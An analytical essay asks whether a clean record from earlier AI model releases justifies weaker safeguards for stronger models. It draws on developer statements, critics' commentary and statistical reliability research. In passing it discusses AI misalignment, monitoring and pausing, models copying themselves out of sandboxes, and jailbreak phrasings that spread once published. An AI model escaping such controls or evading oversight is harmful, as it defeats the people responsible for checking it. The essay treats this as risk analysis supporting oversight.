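# Whether incident-free releases of weaker AI models justify relaxing caution for stronger ones

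## The argument from an incident-free record

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release general-purpose models in series, each usually more capable than the last. Before each release, the developer decides on the model's *safeguards*: training it to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that score text for signs of harm), monitoring by people and software, isolation from outside computer systems, and limits on who can use it. Safeguards cost money and interfere with legitimate work, so after each release without incident, the developer has reason to ask whether it needs all of them.

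Suppose a developer has released several models and detected no serious harm from any of them. It must now choose safeguards for a stronger one, a *frontier model*, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Part of its evidence is an *incident-free record*, a run of releases or uses in which nobody detected serious harm of a stated kind. Some people conclude from such a record that the developer can be less careful.

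1. The developer released earlier models.
2. No serious harm followed.
3. The next model resembles the earlier ones.
4. So the developer can apply less caution to the next model.

The release history is usually public. The claim that no serious harm followed is less certain, because a developer knows only about harms that somebody noticed and reported, and because nobody can count serious harms before deciding what "serious" means. Most of the dispute is about whether the stronger model will resemble the weaker ones, which is a forecast. For the argument to work, the models must be alike in the ways that affect harm. Two models can share a design, a training method and a polite manner, yet only one of them may be able to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

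The argument also has to account for safeguards, which the list leaves out. The developer released the earlier models with safeguards on, so the incident-free record reflects both the models and the safeguards. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard has to give a reason to think it wasn't why there were no incidents.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

"Less caution" can mean any of three things:

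- The developer gave the old model more protection than it needed.
- The developer can keep its safeguards level for the new model.
- The developer can lower its safeguards for the new model.

Suppose a developer gave its old model 5 units of protection when the model needed only 3. If the new model needs 6 units, the developer must add safeguards, even though it overprotected the old model. If the new model needs 5, the same amount of protection is enough. The developer can cut safeguards only if the new model needs less than 5.

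Let *s* be the protection the developer gave the old model, *n₀* the protection the old model needed, and *n₁* the protection the new model needs. The three claims are then *s* > *n₀*, *s* ≥ *n₁* and *s* > *n₁*. If the new model needs more protection than the old one (*n₁* > *n₀*), a developer that can safely lower its safeguards can also safely keep them level, and one that can safely keep them level must have overprotected the old model. Neither inference works in reverse, so each claim on the list needs more evidence than the one above it.

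A developer can show that its old model had more protection than it needed only if it knows what would have happened with less, for instance because it later lifted some restrictions and nothing changed. It also has to estimate how much more dangerous the new model is before it can justify keeping the same safeguards, and it has to show that the excess protection more than covers this added danger before it can justify weaker ones.

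The three claims make sense only for one kind of harm at a time, because real protection has no single scale. A developer may find in the same month that its filters on violent fiction were too strict and that its sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from real systems) was too weak.

A developer can also use the argument to justify lowering safeguards repeatedly. Each cut that passes without an incident becomes part of the record used to justify the next one, and the argument has no built-in stopping point. Researchers who study industrial accidents call this drift normalization of deviance.

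### Misuse and misalignment

The kind of harm matters because an incident-free record can have quite different causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do cognitive work as well as a capable person. It defines *misuse* as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and *misalignment* as the system itself knowingly causing harm against that intent. "Knowingly" here is broad enough to include a bias that the model picked up in training.

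OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines misalignment more broadly than Shah and colleagues do, as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. One of its examples is an action on a user's behalf that has unintended bad effects. Shah and colleagues would class many such cases separately, as mistakes. A developer's record could therefore be free of misalignment under one definition but not the other.

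A record free of misuse does not show that a model is free of misalignment, or the reverse, because the two depend on different things. An absence of misuse depends on people as well as on the model. Attackers may not have tried, may have found the tool too awkward, or may have failed because the model lacked the skill. An absence of misalignment depends on what the model tends to do when it has the means and the opportunity. Even if attackers' motives stay the same, a new model can behave differently from its predecessors once it works alone for a day. It can also behave better than they did and still be far more useful to a criminal. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors. OpenAI explained in its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* that it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse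 or misalignment".

### The case for relaxing

Someone who would never relax, whatever happened, is no longer basing their caution on evidence. If they would take a disaster as proof that the safeguards were too weak, and a quiet year as a sign only that the disaster has not come yet, then no observation could ever persuade them that fewer safeguards are enough. Defenders of the argument can fairly ask their opponents to name, in advance, the evidence that would change their minds.

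They can also point to past forecasts of harm. If a theory implied that a particular model would probably cause harm, and the model didn't, people should have less confidence in the theory. How much less depends on how firmly the theory predicted harm from that model rather than a later one.

Jack Clark has made this case by describing how his own predictions went wrong. He worked at OpenAI in 2019, when the company released its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, and he later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI had warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. Five years later, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) wrote that all of these misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less effect than he and his colleagues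 had expected. He added that they had not listed the most disruptive use, which was churning out low-grade text for money.

Clark attributed part of the error to a habit of asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few groups have that level of skill, and misuse spread only once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let ordinary people join in. He concluded that forecasters like himself can often name the right harms but have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. OpenAI had made a similar point in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that most expert predictions about the field had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult.

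Clark's account is one insider's view of one model, and it supports the argument less than it seems to. Harms that came later, with better systems, suggest that OpenAI misjudged the timing in 2019, but they don't undermine the expectation that stronger models bring new harms. On the toy scale above, his essay is good evidence that GPT-2 needed less protection than its makers feared, but it is little help in judging how much the next model needs.

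Use also reveals things that theory and testing miss, which supports the argument. Shah and colleagues note that even if a company overlooks an ability in its own model, its users will probably find it collectively. OpenAI came to the same view after limited internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods. It wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to pair testing before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause. The company strengthened its safeguards in response to what it saw, then tuned them because the first version was deliberately conservative and interrupted people more than necessary. This tuning relaxed safeguards on the basis of experience, and it is hard to object to because the developer knew which interruptions were needless and was adjusting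 safeguards for the same model that had produced the evidence.

Caution also burdens several groups of people. Users lose time because the extra checks on Astra might pause or stop some long tasks, according to a short news item, *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Tasks that reach the model through another company's software stop instead of waiting for review. According to the same item, OpenAI is opening the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Defenders outside that group have to wait, although Shah and colleagues count rapid patching of critical infrastructure with AI among the ways to protect society from AI attacks. Research suffers too. Shah and colleagues would like to remove dangerous abilities from models, but the methods do not work well yet and may damage too many beneficial uses.

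Developers cannot avoid the burdens simply by keeping a very wide safety margin. Shah and colleagues argue that the margin has to be wider when the next model's abilities are less predictable, and that if those abilities were completely unpredictable, no developer could sustain a wide enough margin.

Clark adds drawbacks of caution that are easier to overlook. He suspects that OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 spurred other groups to build and publish their own versions to prove the company wrong. Holding back would not have worked for long anyway, because by his rough estimate a model that cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 cost about $250 five years later. He also worries that governments seldom give back powers they acquire in the name of an imagined risk. His other points apply to both public regulation and the safeguards a company sets for itself, but this worry applies more to regulation,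 because a company can reverse its own rules fairly easily.

### OpenAI's continuous and discontinuous views

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI contrasted two views of AI progress. It used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer who expects such a jump cannot learn much from ordinary releases, because the system that matters would be unlike all of them. The best it can do is practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example.

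OpenAI now holds the continuous view, on which the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is a modest step from the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. From this the company derives *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing systems in steps so that it can learn from each. It concluded that, on the continuous view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

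The argument from an incident-free record claims that an old model received more protection than it needed, and that the next model therefore needs less. OpenAI's remark about GPT-2 comes close to the first claim, but OpenAI did not make the second. It warned against assuming "alignment by default" and called lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It wrote that systems need additional safety measures as they become more powerful, and that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. If a model's risks outgrew its benefits, OpenAI wrote, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model itself.

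Iterative deployment produces evidence that can lead a developer to loosen or tighten safeguards. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023, copied on the Alignment Forum), OpenAI argued for a tight loop of release and learning, but also said it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of growing risks. A few weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra required stronger safeguards than any earlier model, during development and before release. OpenAI continued to release in steps throughout this period.

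In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment at the current margin, with proper precautions, but thought it worth having only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He disagreed that progress has been continuous. In his view there have already been several jumps between models, and what matters is whether the old precautions still work after a jump, or still match the threats. He argued that a developer that waits for visible damage before it reacts to exponential growth will react too late. He wrote that the worries about GPT-2 look silly now only in hindsight, because nobody knew at the time whether they were justified, and a staged release was a way to find out while OpenAI could still turn the model off.

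Continuity is compatible with quite different policies. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also rely on it, in a more exact form called *approximate continuity*, in which general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They allow for surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. They don't assume that progress is smooth over calendar time, because AI systems that automate research could make those inputs grow faster. They infer from smooth progress that a developer can foresee the next dangerous ability and build the safeguards before it arrives, for example by hardening sandboxes before models are able to copy themselves out of them. Google DeepMind therefore treats continuity as a reason to raise safeguards on schedule, whereas OpenAI uses it to explain why GPT-2 got too much caution.

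Continuous progress can also be fast. A contributor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, made this point in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend extrapolated from past data, and a trend can be both predictable and alarming. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the change beginning within a few years. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He added that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a great deal from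 what it had released before.

### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked there when the company launched GPT-2. In March 2025 he praised most of the new statement but attacked the passage on GPT-2, in posts that Nolan reported. He first objected that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for doing so. None of this rested on a belief in sudden AGI. If he is right, OpenAI described its best early example of iterative deployment as the alternative to iterative deployment.

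His second complaint bears directly on incident-free records. Brundage felt that the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a developer should "just keep shipping" unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The burden of proof can decide the case before anyone looks at the new model. If developers may drop safeguards unless somebody demonstrates a danger, an incident-free record nearly settles the matter, since by definition it contains no demonstrated serious harm. If safeguards must stay until somebody demonstrates that they are unnecessary, the developer still has to show that the record applies to a model nobody has used yet.

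Brundage inferred OpenAI's attitude from the tone of its statement, but other passages in the statement suggest the opposite, especially the one about acting before risks fully materialize. His worry is better founded as a prediction of how people inside a company might use the GPT-2 story than as a summary of OpenAI's stated policy. The MIRI contributor went further, arguing that a company that tells the world its product might cause human extinction has to show that it won't, and that it would be perverse to ask the public to prove the danger.

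The burden of proof should probably depend on the severity of the harm. A developer that loosens a filter on rude jokes can watch what happens and tighten it again. Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms in the wild before deciding what to do, and accept that developers must therefore prepare without clear evidence. This revives the complaint that such caution is unfalsifiable, but they reasonably reply that a developer can make a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer may use tests to show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or have skilled attackers try to defeat the safeguards and report how far they got. Either kind of evidence can justify relaxing caution, and both come from the model that the developer is about to release.

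Critics of the argument from past releases rely mainly on three objections:

- A stronger model may cross a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it could cause a kind of severe harm that no earlier model could have caused.
- Many of the people who warn of catastrophe never expected it from the weaker models, so its absence so far fits their view as well as it fits the optimists'.
- Survival is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because people can look back over a long quiet record only in a world where none has yet struck.

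## What an incident-free record proves about the system that produced it

The argument from an incident-free record is easiest to make for a single system that never changes. Suppose a developer keeps the same model, safeguards and mix of users, and counts how long it goes without a serious harm. We then don't have to ask whether an old record applies to a new version, and we can set aside for now how survival affects what people get to observe. Even so, the record supports weaker claims than most people would guess.

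### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of causing the harm, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a large *p*. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of *p* that would have given the run only a 5% chance of happening:

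(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded their fellow surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The 1995 paper gives the rule for more than 30 trials. Shorter runs need the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

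If each of a developer's releases counts as one trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the chance of an incident per release after 20 clean releases. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clean releases, which would take 250 years at one a month.

The bound shows how little 20 trials can rule out. It is not an estimate of the true risk, which may be zero. If each release carried a 1% risk of serious harm, the developer would still complete 20 releases without any 82% of the time. With a 3.4% risk, it would do so half the time.

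### What counts as a trial

Twenty releases is a small sample, so someone defending the record might prefer to count conversations. After a billion conversations without an incident, the rule of three gives a risk of at most about three in a billion per conversation. That limit still allows about three incidents in the next billion conversations, even though it sounds far more reassuring than 14% per release.

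The two counts agree. If the billion conversations were spread evenly over 20 releases, each release covered 50 million. A rate of three per billion conversations is then 0.15 per release, which is what the rule of three gives for 20 releases. Counting in smaller units gives a smaller rate but adds no evidence. Whatever the unit, a clean stretch does not rule out a rate that would produce about three events in the next stretch of the same length, or about nine if usage triples.

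The choice of unit matters when most of the exposure is harmless. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from aviation. Flight-control failures that affect safety are most likely at take-off and landing, so it may make more sense to state the risk per flight than per hour. Most conversations with an AI model carry little risk, like hours of level cruising. If only one in a million involves a user with both the intention and the means to do serious damage, a billion conversations contain 1,000 relevant trials, and the upper bound on the risk in each of those is 0.3%.

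Unnoticed harms weaken the record further. If people detect only one harm in ten, a billion conversations with no detected harm are compatible with about 30 actual harms.

The most doubtful assumption is that conversations are independent. All conversations with a model depend on the same training and filters, so a single flaw can affect every one of them. Suppose harm can occur only if somebody discovers a form of words that gets past the model's refusals in any conversation, and that the chance of discovery is the same each month. A clean year then contains only 12 relevant trials, even if it also contains a billion conversations, and the upper bound on the monthly chance of discovery is 22%. Once somebody publishes the method, thousands of people may use it before the developer can respond.

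### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote about systems whose failure could kill people. The standard they discussed most, for civil airliners, allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, even though the limit looks absurdly strict for a single aircraft. Small failure rates add up in the same way across many copies of an AI model.

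Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free running it would take to show that software meets such a standard. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a *prior* (a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is) and updates it as evidence arrives. They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate, and gave the observer a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of running for another *t* hours without one is

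*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

So 1,000 clean hours give even odds of another 1,000, and a one in 11 chance of another 10,000. To get even odds of a billion more clean hours, an observer must first watch a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

A more confident prior reduces the testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In another of their examples, the observer wants even odds that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

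Developers also cannot easily reach very high reliability by debugging. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Reliability improved less than fourfold for almost 12 times the testing. Progress slows because testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so if a developer patches a system every week, its earlier record does not fully apply to the current version.

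Littlewood and Strigini accept that data from very large numbers of copies in use have shown some complex software to be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But these data were collected after the switches entered service, so nobody could have relied on them when deciding whether to start using the switches.

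In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it may not be an obstacle for modest claims. For example, about three million clean conversations, properly checked, would be enough to show that a chatbot insults fewer than one user in a million, provided the conversations are close to independent.

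### When trials might share a cause

Few assessors can be certain that their trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyzes the effect of slight doubt about independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors with vaguer beliefs and to records that contain a few failures.

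Their model has two unknowns: *x*, the probability that any given test fails, and *λ*, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent. If *λ* is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. At the extreme, where *λ* is 1, every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a failure probability just above one in 10,000 then has almost a 0.9999 chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million, so more tests do not raise the chance of seeing a failure.

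In Salako and Zhao's method, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete prior. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that leaves the least confidence in the system. In one example, the assessor wants to show that a safety system fails at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it must act). Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000.

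The table applies their formula to this assessor. The last column adds a 5% prior belief that the results are positively correlated, meaning they tend to cluster.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% belief in clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
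| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Confidence in the last column rises to about 90% and then collapses, even though the system never fails. In this example, a good system still fails once in 100,000 demands, so its chance of passing a million independent tests is only about one in 22,000. A worse system whose tests either all pass or all fail would pass them with a probability of 0.9999. A clean run of that length is so unlikely from the good system that the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the system is the worse one.

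Salako and Zhao also report a case with 100,000 tests and no failures. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives even a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 0.1, or one failure in ten. Salako and Zhao call the difference four orders of magnitude, though their figures give a factor of about 2,000.

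A test run without failures may be misleading for ordinary reasons. The tests may have been easier than real use, or the procedure for spotting failures may have missed some. A developer's clean record could be misleading in the same way if no skilled attacker has tried yet or if victims never reported anything.

Confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults at all, because a clean run of any length could be the result of a faultless system. In another example, an assessor of a nuclear reactor's protection system starts out 70% confident that its software is fault-free. With a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence that the system meets the target rises towards 93% and stays there. Salako and Zhao think fault-free software is a realistic possibility for some simple protection systems, but not for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning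 to do a complicated job.

Large AI models are also products of machine learning, so nobody should expect them to be faultless in general. But a weak model can be nearly faultless with respect to one particular harm. If it cannot write working attack code, it has practically no chance of carrying out a serious cyberattack, however often people ask. The claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing is called an *inability argument*, and it rests on evidence about what the model can do. A clean record adds a little support to a conclusion the developer already had good reason to believe.

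A few failures can help build confidence in a system. If one test fails and the next ones pass, the results cannot all be copies of the first, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. In many of Salako and Zhao's cases, confidence can then grow towards certainty, although this takes much more operation without failures. Similarly, a developer that has caught and investigated a few small incidents may know more than one that has never recorded any, because it at least knows that its detection works.

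The figures in the table are worst cases, the lowest confidence that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. They don't mean that a long clean run makes a system more dangerous. An assessor with good evidence against shared causes can use the ordinary calculation. The model is also crude, since it links each test only to the one before and assumes the link is always equally strong. Salako and Zhao find cases where assuming independence does little harm.

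But even if independence is granted, the amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to support the claim. An assessor who specifies those same beliefs only roughly, and assumes the worst about the rest, can need 46,861.

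### Records earned with safeguards in place

Suppose the system includes a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Let *h* be the number of harms that would happen in a year without the filter, and *q* the share that still happen with it. The expected number of incidents is *h* × *q*. A year without incidents puts an upper limit of about three on this product, but does not limit *h* or *q* separately.

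Many combinations of *h* (the harms expected each year without the filter) and *q* (the fraction the filter lets through) fit the same record. If *h* is 3 and *q* is 1, the hazard is small and the filter is useless. If *h* is 3,000 and *q* is 0.001, the hazard is large and the filter stops all but one harm in 1,000. Both give three expected incidents a year, so a clean year is equally likely under either and, by Bayes' theorem, doesn't change the odds between them. If the developer now removes the filter, it should expect three harms a year in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

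Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, which means that the data alone cannot separate two possible causes. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that software reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Removing a safeguard changes the environment in which the model works.

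The clean record is still good evidence for leaving this model's safeguards as they are. It cannot justify removing one unless the developer knows something about *h* or *q* separately.

One way to learn about *h* is to count the attempts that the filter blocked. In a billion conversations, 50,000 blocked requests would suggest a much greater hazard than five would. Somebody has to read a sample, because many may come from novelists and chemistry students. The count also leaves out people who never tried because they knew about the filter, and attacks that the filter failed to recognize. So a large number of genuine attempts is strong evidence that the hazard is real, while a small number is weaker evidence that it isn't.

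The developer can also withdraw the safeguard for a small, randomly chosen group of users and compare them with everyone else. If there are two filters in a row, the developer can switch off the outer one and count what reaches the inner one. For severe harms, it should run the experiment in a sandbox, with hired attackers and no access to real systems, because a single incident among real users could be the catastrophe the safeguard was meant to prevent.

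The rule of three applies to these trials too. If the developer removes a filter from 1% of a billion conversations and sees no harm, it has ten million clean trials. The upper bound on the incident rate is then three in ten million, which still allows 300 incidents across the full billion. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each incident would be.

### Comparing the added harm with the cost of the safeguard

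A developer should relax a safeguard when the expected added harm is less than the cost of keeping it. Let Δ*p* be the increase in the probability of an incident per conversation, *N* the number of conversations in a year, *H* the loss from one incident, and *C* the yearly cost of the safeguard, including delays and blocked legitimate work. The rule is to relax when

Δ*p* × *N* × *H* < *C*

Suppose the developer has run the trial just described, with ten million conversations, no safeguard and no harm of any kind. It expects a billion conversations next year, and the safeguard costs $10 million a year. The table applies the rule to a mild harm and a vast one.

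| | Mild harm | Vast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per incident | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Incidents next year at the upper bound | 300 | 300 |
| Loss at the upper bound | $300,000 | $3 trillion |
| Incidents a year at which the safeguard pays for itself | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Clean conversations needed to show a lower rate | 300,000 | 3 trillion |

The trial was more than 30 times as long as it needed to be for the mild harm, so the developer can drop the safeguard even on the pessimistic assumption that all 300 incidents will happen. The same trial was 300,000 times too short for the vast harm, and a long enough one would take 3,000 years at a billion conversations a year. Mild, frequent harms are also easier to study because they soon appear in the data, so the developer can measure their rate instead of inferring it from a lack of incidents.

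The upper bound is only a rough guide to expected loss, which depends on the average of the risk levels the developer thinks possible, weighted by their probability. The bound is deliberately higher than that average. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds chosen for caution can backfire when used to make decisions, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds, as a developer might when adding up the risks of many harms.

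Using the average estimate leads to the same decisions in this example. If the developer starts by treating every possible value of the risk as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in ten million. It would then expect about 100 incidents next year instead of 300. The mild harm would cost $100,000 and the vast one $1 trillion.

Better information about the model could change the decision on the vast harm. Suppose thorough tests convince the developer that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the model can cause it. Even if a model with that ability were certain to cause the harm once next year, the expected loss would be $10,000, and the developer could drop the safeguard. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the developer should keep the safeguard. The break-even point is one in 1,000, so to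 drop the safeguard the developer has to be more than 99.9% sure that the model cannot cause the harm. The clean trial adds very little to that confidence, because a model that causes one such disaster per billion conversations has a 99% chance of getting through ten million without one.

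## Whether the record carries over to a stronger model

A new model has no record yet, so a developer choosing safeguards for it has to rely on the record of a different system. Engineers have the same problem when they replace a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, or when a self-driving car tested in winter is driven in summer. Some of them have worked out how much of the old record they can count as evidence in the new situation.

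The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if an identical system ran under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it is fair to object that this is too strict. A small change can wreck a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though a little less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

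### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) tried to quantify how far a record carries over to a new system. They assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same environment, as when a power plant replaces one reactor protection system with another. They also assume that the assessor can state a confidence, *c*, that the new system is no more likely than the old one to fail when it has to act. The assessor claims to know nothing else about the new system, and the result is a worst case, as in Salako and Zhao's method.

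Say the assessor knows that the old system fails on one demand in 1,000, and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system fails as often as the old one if the assessor is right, and every time if the assessor is wrong. Its expected probability of failure is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

This is about 100 times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Strigini (2025) gave a similar example in workshop slides. If engineers are 90% sure of an analysis that puts the risk at one in ten million, and the risk is one in 100 if the analysis is wrong, they should put the overall risk at about one in 1,000.

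Assessors are seldom certain about the old system either. In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The table shows the worst-case expected probability that the new system fails on a demand, after it has passed different numbers of tests without a failure.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
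|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten clean tests of the new system cut the worst-case chance of failure from 11.1% to 0.51%, because a system that fails nearly every time would not pass them all. But the figure never drops below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor is sure only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and a new system that is no worse could still fail that often. This limit disappears if the assessor has grounds to think that the old system may be faultless. If the assessor is 50% confident of that and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about four in 100,000.

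Littlewood and colleagues also found that using beliefs about the old system as starting beliefs about the new one, then updating on the new system's tests, is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, where the old system's average failure rate is about one in 1,000, this method gives a failure probability of about nine in a million after 100,000 clean tests, while the true worst case is 26 in a million. The error arises because, if the old system was terrible, the new one can be better and still be mediocre, and a mediocre system passes tests that a terrible one would fail.

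A follow-up paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), estimates how much a self-driving car's safe record in one season should count in another. In its example, a car has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of the winter driving situations and 9% of the summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean situations in winter provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. If the assessor already has 200 clean summer situations, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises confidence that the car meets its target from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving adds little.

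So an old record keeps roughly an eighth of its value, even though the car did not change and its surroundings became easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car itself for future work. That fraction depends on the numbers they chose, and nobody should apply it to AI models, but it is hard to see why a weaker model's record would keep more of its value for a stronger model in harder uses.

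### Growing from a small start

Other researchers keep the system fixed and study how fast its use can grow. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Nobody can show before certification that a new aircraft type will fly for its whole working life without a catastrophic software failure, but regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

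Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022; earlier version 2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly such a fleet can grow. The assessor needs some prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, or so few that they hardly matter over the period being assessed. If that prior confidence is 80%, an accident-free period of any length supports about 90% confidence in a further accident-free period three times as long. One test car that drives for a month without an accident justifies three cars for the next month and, if they have no accidents either, nine for the month after. If those nine also have none, the fleet has completed 13 accident-free car-months, which supports the same confidence in 39 more, or about 4.3 months of driving for nine cars.

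An assessor who began in complete ignorance could conclude much less. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for that case, 13 clean car-months support 90% confidence in only 1.4 more clean months. Most of the difference comes from what the assessor knew before any car was driven.

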